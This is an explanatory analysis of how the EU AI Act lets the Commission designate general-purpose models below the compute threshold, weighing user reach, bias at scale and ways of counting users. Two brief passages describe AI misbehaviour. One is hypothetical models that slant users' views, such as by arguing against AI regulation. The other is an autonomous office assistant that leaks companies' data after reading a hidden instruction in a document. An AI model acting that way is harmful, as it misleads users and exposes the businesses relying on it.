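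In its online FAQ on the Act, the European Commission explains that it has the power to designate models because some may present systemic risks without meeting the compute threshold. It adds that providers of models below 10^25 FLOP are not expected to notify it or comply with the upper-tier duties unless it has designated their model. This is hard to reconcile with Article 51(1)(a), which classifies a frontier model automatically whatever its compute. But while the Commission keeps to this position, designation is in practice almost the only way for a model below the threshold to enter the upper tier.

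### The seven criteria in Annex XIII

Annex XIII lists what the Commission must take into account before it designates a model. The table summarises the annex from Prighter's copy.

| Point | Criterion | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | Scale of training |
| (b) | Quality or size of the training data | Scale of training |
| (c) | Training compute, or the estimated cost, time or energy of training | Scale of training |
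| (d) | Types of input and output, with state-of-the-art thresholds for each | Capability |
| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including adaptability, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Capability |
| (f) | High impact on the internal market due to reach | Use |
| (g) | Number of registered end users | Use |

The annex does not weight the criteria or specify how many a model must meet. Points (a) to (c) largely overlap, because training compute depends mostly on the numbers of parameters and tokens. A large training run therefore counts in favour of designation three times, while a small model with many users stands out on few of the criteria.

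A single factor may still be enough for designation. The European Commission writes that a model's autonomy or use of tools, both part of point (e), "can be decisive". By the same reasoning, reach could be decisive too, although the Commission has not said so.

Point (g) sets no numerical threshold and counts only registered users. A chatbot that people can use without an account could have a large audience but few registered end users.

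### The figure of 10,000 business users

Point (f) is the only criterion with a numerical threshold. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market once 10,000 or more registered business users in the EU have access to it. Reaching that threshold meets only one of seven criteria and has no further effect until the Commission makes a decision. The compute presumption is stronger, because it places a model above 10^25 FLOP in the upper tier unless the provider successfully rebuts it.

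The figure of 10,000 business users almost certainly comes from the Digital Markets Act. According to Prighter's *Gatekeepers* page, the gatekeeper presumption in Article 3(2)(b) sets thresholds of 10,000 yearly active business users and 45 million end users in the Union. The EU adopted that law in September 2022, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital Markets Act* page, over a year before the same figure appeared in the draft AI Act of November 2023. The number, the limitation to businesses established in the Union and the use of a presumption all match, but the link is an inference because the legislators do not appear to have explained the figure.

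The Digital Markets Act requires a company to meet both user thresholds and a test of turnover or market value. The AI Act kept only the threshold of 10,000 business users and replaced "active" with "registered", so a business that signed up once and never came back still counts.

The number also served a different purpose in the Digital Markets Act, whose stated aim is to make digital markets "contestable and fair". If ten thousand businesses need a platform to reach their customers, that is a reasonable sign of market power. But businesses that draft letters with an AI model may be able to switch to another one next month, and their number is little evidence of whether the model is biased or unsafe.

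The 2023 negotiations initially treated scale and capability separately. That October, Google asked negotiators to reject a planned tier for "general purpose systems at scale". The law firm CMS recalls that the proposals discussed in December still dealt separately with "very capable foundation models" and systems "used at scale". The final Act combines the two ideas, which causes most of the legal difficulty. It has a single upper tier defined by capability, but uses a model's reach as a criterion for including it in that tier.

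### Whether reach alone can justify designation

The argument that it can has three steps:

1. Article 51(1)(b) allows designation for equivalent capabilities "or an impact".
2. Annex XIII treats wide reach as a source of high impact on the internal market.
3. A widely used model can therefore have the required impact without unusual capabilities.

The wording of Article 51(1)(b) supports the first step well. If a model always needed frontier capabilities, the words "or an impact" would add nothing, and courts avoid readings that leave part of a law without effect. The move from the second step to the third is weak, because a "high" impact is not necessarily an "equivalent" one. A model with 10,000 business users is presumed to have a high impact, but its impact may be far smaller than a leading model's. The conclusion holds only for models with much greater reach.

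Recital 111, on the European Commission's page, also supports this side, because it joins high-impact capabilities and reach with "or". The recital can help interpret a vague word such as "impact", though it cannot create a rule that Article 51 lacks.

Article 52(5) is better evidence because it is an operative provision. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, when a provider asks for reassessment, the Commission applies the Annex XIII criteria to decide whether the model still presents systemic risks. Two of those criteria measure only use, so use must at least contribute to a finding of systemic risk. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from before the guidelines, the Commission similarly accepts that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding".

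The opposing argument starts from the definition of systemic risk:

1. Designation places a model in the class of models "with systemic risk".
2. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.
3. A model without such capabilities cannot pose a risk that is specific to them.
4. Reach alone therefore cannot justify designation.

Article 3(65) mentions reach only as one way in which a risk that already stems from high-impact capabilities can affect the Union market. The Austrian regulator, RTR, reads it this way in *GPAI models and risk levels of AI models*, which describes systemic risks as specific to a model with high-impact capabilities. The Commission uses the same reasoning to let providers rebut the compute presumption.

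The argument fails at its last step because Article 51(1) classifies a model that meets either of its conditions, without requiring separate proof of a systemic risk. Applying the definition of systemic risk strictly would also leave the words "or an impact" without effect. The European Commission's position is not fully consistent, because it accepts in its guidelines that a model without high-impact capabilities presents no systemic risks, yet reserves the right to designate the same model later under Annex XIII. If the definition were decisive, the Commission could do so only after the model had gained those capabilities.

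The definition of "systemic risk" in Article 3(65) also causes a problem after designation, because it determines which risks the provider must assess and mitigate under Article 55. A provider designated only because of its model's reach could accept the designation and then argue that the model poses no systemic risks as defined, which would leave it little to assess.

Opponents can also cite the end of Recital 111, under which the Commission should decide "on the basis of an overall assessment" of the criteria. This rules out designating a model automatically once it reaches 10,000 business users. But it does not require a high result on every criterion, and the Commission can conclude that one very strong factor outweighs several weak ones.

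Reach can therefore probably be the main reason for a designation, provided the Commission examines the other criteria too. A decision based only on 10,000 registrations would be easy to attack in court, but one based on tens of millions of users and evidence of harm would have a fair chance of being upheld. In January 2024, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* listed the underlying problem, aligning systemic risks with highly capable models, among the challenges facing the new rules.

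### Bias multiplied by millions of users

Whether the Commission should use this power depends on what harm wide use causes. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another external study for the Joint Research Centre, gives the fullest answer. It looks for risks that exist only because many people use the same model.

Its main candidate is bias, meaning a tendency to select information or frame a subject in a particular way. An assistant influences what its users read and how they understand it. The effect on one person may be slight, but it adds up across many users. Suppose a slanted assistant changes the mind of one user in 1,000 about a political question. With 50,000 users, it changes 50 minds, but with 50 million it changes 50,000, all in the same direction, which could decide a close vote.

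The study gives four examples. A model might argue against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it, repeat gender stereotypes in stories, treat American customs as normal everywhere, or spread errors about climate change. None of this requires frontier capability or an attacker. The harm comes from ordinary use, whereas many frontier dangers involve deliberate misuse.

Röttger and colleagues consider these risks less severe than those at the frontier and write that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes". But they think risks from reach are almost certainly materialising already, while experts disagree about how likely the catastrophic ones are. Their claim about severity is more convincing than their claim that the risks are already materialising, because the study's examples are hypothetical and it cites no measurements of how far a biased assistant shifts its users' opinions.

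It also leaves out where a model is used. A model with few users may still be important if those users are hospitals, power companies or banks. The study acknowledges this alternative meaning of reach but sets it aside. A count of users would therefore miss a model that most of Europe's banks relied on for the same decision.

### How to count a model's users

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model by giving it an input and getting a response. Typing a question into a chatbot or uploading a document for analysis counts, but reading an AI-written article or having a spam filter sort one's email does not. If such indirect exposure counted, nearly every internet user would be included in the reach of every major model. Reach includes people who use the model through any product that contains it, not just the developer's own.

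Companies that give people access to a model would report three monthly figures for it:

- the number of registered users who sent it more than N requests through a user interface, such as a website or an app
- the number of internet addresses from which unregistered users did the same
- the number of customers who sent it more than N requests through an application programming interface (API), the connection through which other companies' software calls the model.

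The regulator would add up the figures from all companies. The API figure is the least reliable on its own, because one API customer may run an app with a million users. The study therefore has the app's operator report as well.

Suppose a developer's own chatbot has 1.2 million registered users, and another website gives 300,000 unregistered users access to the same model. The developer also has 5,000 API customers, one of which runs an app with 900,000 users. The total is 2,405,000. Without a report from the app's operator, the developer would count only 1,505,000 and miss more than a third of the users.

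The method counts some people twice. If 500,000 people use both the chatbot and the app, the true total is about 1.9 million, so double counting would change the result if the cut-off were 2 million. Röttger and colleagues expect the overall effect of double counting to be negligible but give no data.

The study rejects all public figures, though they would be much easier to collect. Download counts, "likes" on model-sharing sites, search volume, press coverage and academic citations measure popularity, not how many people in the EU used a model last month. One download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers. Closed models have no downloads, and a provider could manipulate some of the other measures.

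The study rejects surveys too. The Act classifies models, and people who know that they use ChatGPT rarely know which model answers them. A regulator would also have to survey a large, representative sample repeatedly, perhaps every month, to notice when a model crossed the cut-off.

Even the companies' own data may not follow the legal definition of a model. All of a provider's versions from one large pre-training run count as the same model, and the European Commission notes that outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell which releases are the same model. A company that offers three versions under different names might report three modest usage totals that the regulator would have to combine.

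A larger obstacle is that the study uses "provider" for anyone who makes a model available to users, including a cloud company that offers someone else's model. Under the Act, such a company is normally not the model's provider, and Chapter V binds only providers. Röttger and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the Act allows the reporting they propose. Without that reporting, the regulator could ask a developer for its own figures but would lack the reports from other companies needed for a meaningful total.

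### Where to set the thresholds

The proposal needs two thresholds, one of which determines which companies have to report at all. According to the study, a plausible figure for this threshold would probably be in the thousands of users, counted across all the models a company offers, so hundreds of companies would have to report. The regulator could adjust this threshold to cover a chosen share of use, such as 90% of users, or a chosen number of companies, such as the largest 100.

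The other threshold determines when a model's reach becomes relevant to its systemic risk. Röttger and colleagues expect a few models to have many millions of users and many others to have very few. They suggest a threshold in the millions of users to capture only the most widely used models.

Nobody can set either number well yet, because little public information exists on how many people use each model, and even less for the EU alone. The study therefore suggests starting the reports several months before fixing the thresholds or imposing any duties. N, the number of requests that makes someone a user, should be above one to exclude people who only tried the model, but low enough to include casual users.

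A threshold in the millions is far stricter than the presumption in Annex XIII. If 10,000 businesses each have 20 employees who use a model, the model has 200,000 users, a tenth of a 2 million threshold. But a chatbot with 30 million private users and only a few thousand business customers would easily pass the study's test without triggering the presumption in point (f).

### The study's own doubts

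Röttger and colleagues conclude that a reach criterion is feasible, but they do not conclude that the EU should adopt one. They list three reasons for hesitation and decline to weigh them against the benefits. First, a criterion based only on reach would burden more providers and could dilute the Act's focus on frontier capabilities. Second, an emphasis on bias could make the law more controversial where people regard bias as a political rather than a technical matter. Third, the regulator would need experts on social effects as well as security, which could strain its limited resources.

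Dilution seems the most serious of these. A unit with a few dozen evaluators cannot examine hundreds of companies' user reports and the political leanings of popular chatbots without taking time from its work on weapons and cyberattacks. A threshold of several million users would reduce the problem because few models would pass it. Many of those may already be in the upper tier because of their compute, so the criterion would add few models and little work, but it would also be less useful.

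Röttger and colleagues also check whether the upper-tier duties would address bias. They use the third draft of the code of practice, in which all four main risks come from frontier capabilities. Discrimination and threats to democratic processes appear only among further risks that a provider may consider. They nevertheless find most of the commitments general enough to cover bias. For example, a provider's report on its model could include tests for bias alongside tests for dangerous capabilities. This shows only that the duties are compatible with work on bias, not that they require it.

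### An office assistant used by 40,000 businesses

Suppose a software company trains a language model with 8 billion parameters on 10.4 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.04 × 10^13) ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP

It builds the model into its office software, which 40,000 EU businesses use, to draft emails, summarise documents and suggest wording for staff appraisals. The model is probably a general-purpose model, because it generates text and its training used five times the compute in the Commission's rule of thumb for such models. That compute is a twentieth of the amount that triggers the compute presumption, and the model's abilities are far behind the frontier. The model can enter the upper tier only by designation.

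The 40,000 businesses are four times the number in point (f), so the presumption probably applies if the assistant comes with every copy of the software. The test in the annex is whether the model "has been made available" to registered business users, not whether they use it. The company could object that the businesses registered for the software rather than the model, and that only 4,000 of them have ever used the assistant, but both objections are weak under that wording.

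The rest of the assessment favours the company. The model is small, cheap and unexceptional on benchmarks. If the businesses average 25 employees each, it has a million registered end users. If a fifth of them use the assistant in a given month, its reach by the study's definition is 200,000, well short of millions. The Commission should not designate the model on these facts, because it could do so only by giving the presumption in point (f) a weight that neither the annex nor the recital supports.

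The assistant's use by 40,000 businesses would be a much better reason to designate its modest model if the assistant could also send emails, change files and approve invoices without supervision. Autonomy and tools count under point (e), and a hidden instruction in an incoming document might then cause the assistant to leak data from thousands of companies.

If the Commission did designate the original assistant, some of the duties would address its risks better than others. Model evaluation could help a great deal. The company could have the assistant write the same appraisal for a man and a woman, in every official EU language, and compare the results. But the duty to assess risks covers only systemic risks, which the Act defines as specific to high-impact capabilities, and the company could argue that stereotypes in appraisals are not. Incident reporting would catch little, since slow,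 cumulative bias rarely produces a single serious incident. Protecting the parameters from tampering would be worthwhile, because one altered copy could affect every customer, but protecting them from theft would do almost no good if anyone can download a better model.

If the software company downloaded the model from an open-source developer instead of training it, the duties would fall on the developer. The developer may not know about the 40,000 businesses, and none of them are registered as its users, but under the study's definition they still add to the model's reach. The developer could lose its exemption from the documentation duties because of another company's commercial success, while that company, which decides how employees see the assistant, would have no duties under Chapter V.

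### No designated model so far

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model under Article 51(1)(b) by early December 2026. Its pages explain the power but do not name any model designated under it. Article 52(6) also requires the Commission to publish a list of all models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of confidential information. No such list seems to be available sixteen months after Chapter V began to apply.

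Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent extra questions to the providers of some models in August, so the Office treats those models as upper-tier. This treatment does not imply a designation, because the compute presumption is enough to explain it.

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). This is separate from designation under the AI Act, though the two are easily confused. According to *EU Designates ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox Under DSA* (Mills, 2026), ChatGPT counts as a very large online search engine because OpenAI reported that it had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had until the end of November to assess and mitigate the service's systemic risks, and it faces fines of up to 6% of its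 worldwide turnover if it fails to comply.

That designation covers a service rather than a model, which better suits risks that come from wide use. People keep using a chatbot while its operator replaces the model behind it, sometimes every few months. A designation under the AI Act would apply to the old model, and the Commission would have to repeat the process for the new one. The Digital Services Act avoids this problem, but only for the kinds of service it regulates. An assistant inside office software is not obviously a platform or a search engine, so if wide use made it dangerous, Article 51(1)(b) might be the only one of the two routes available.
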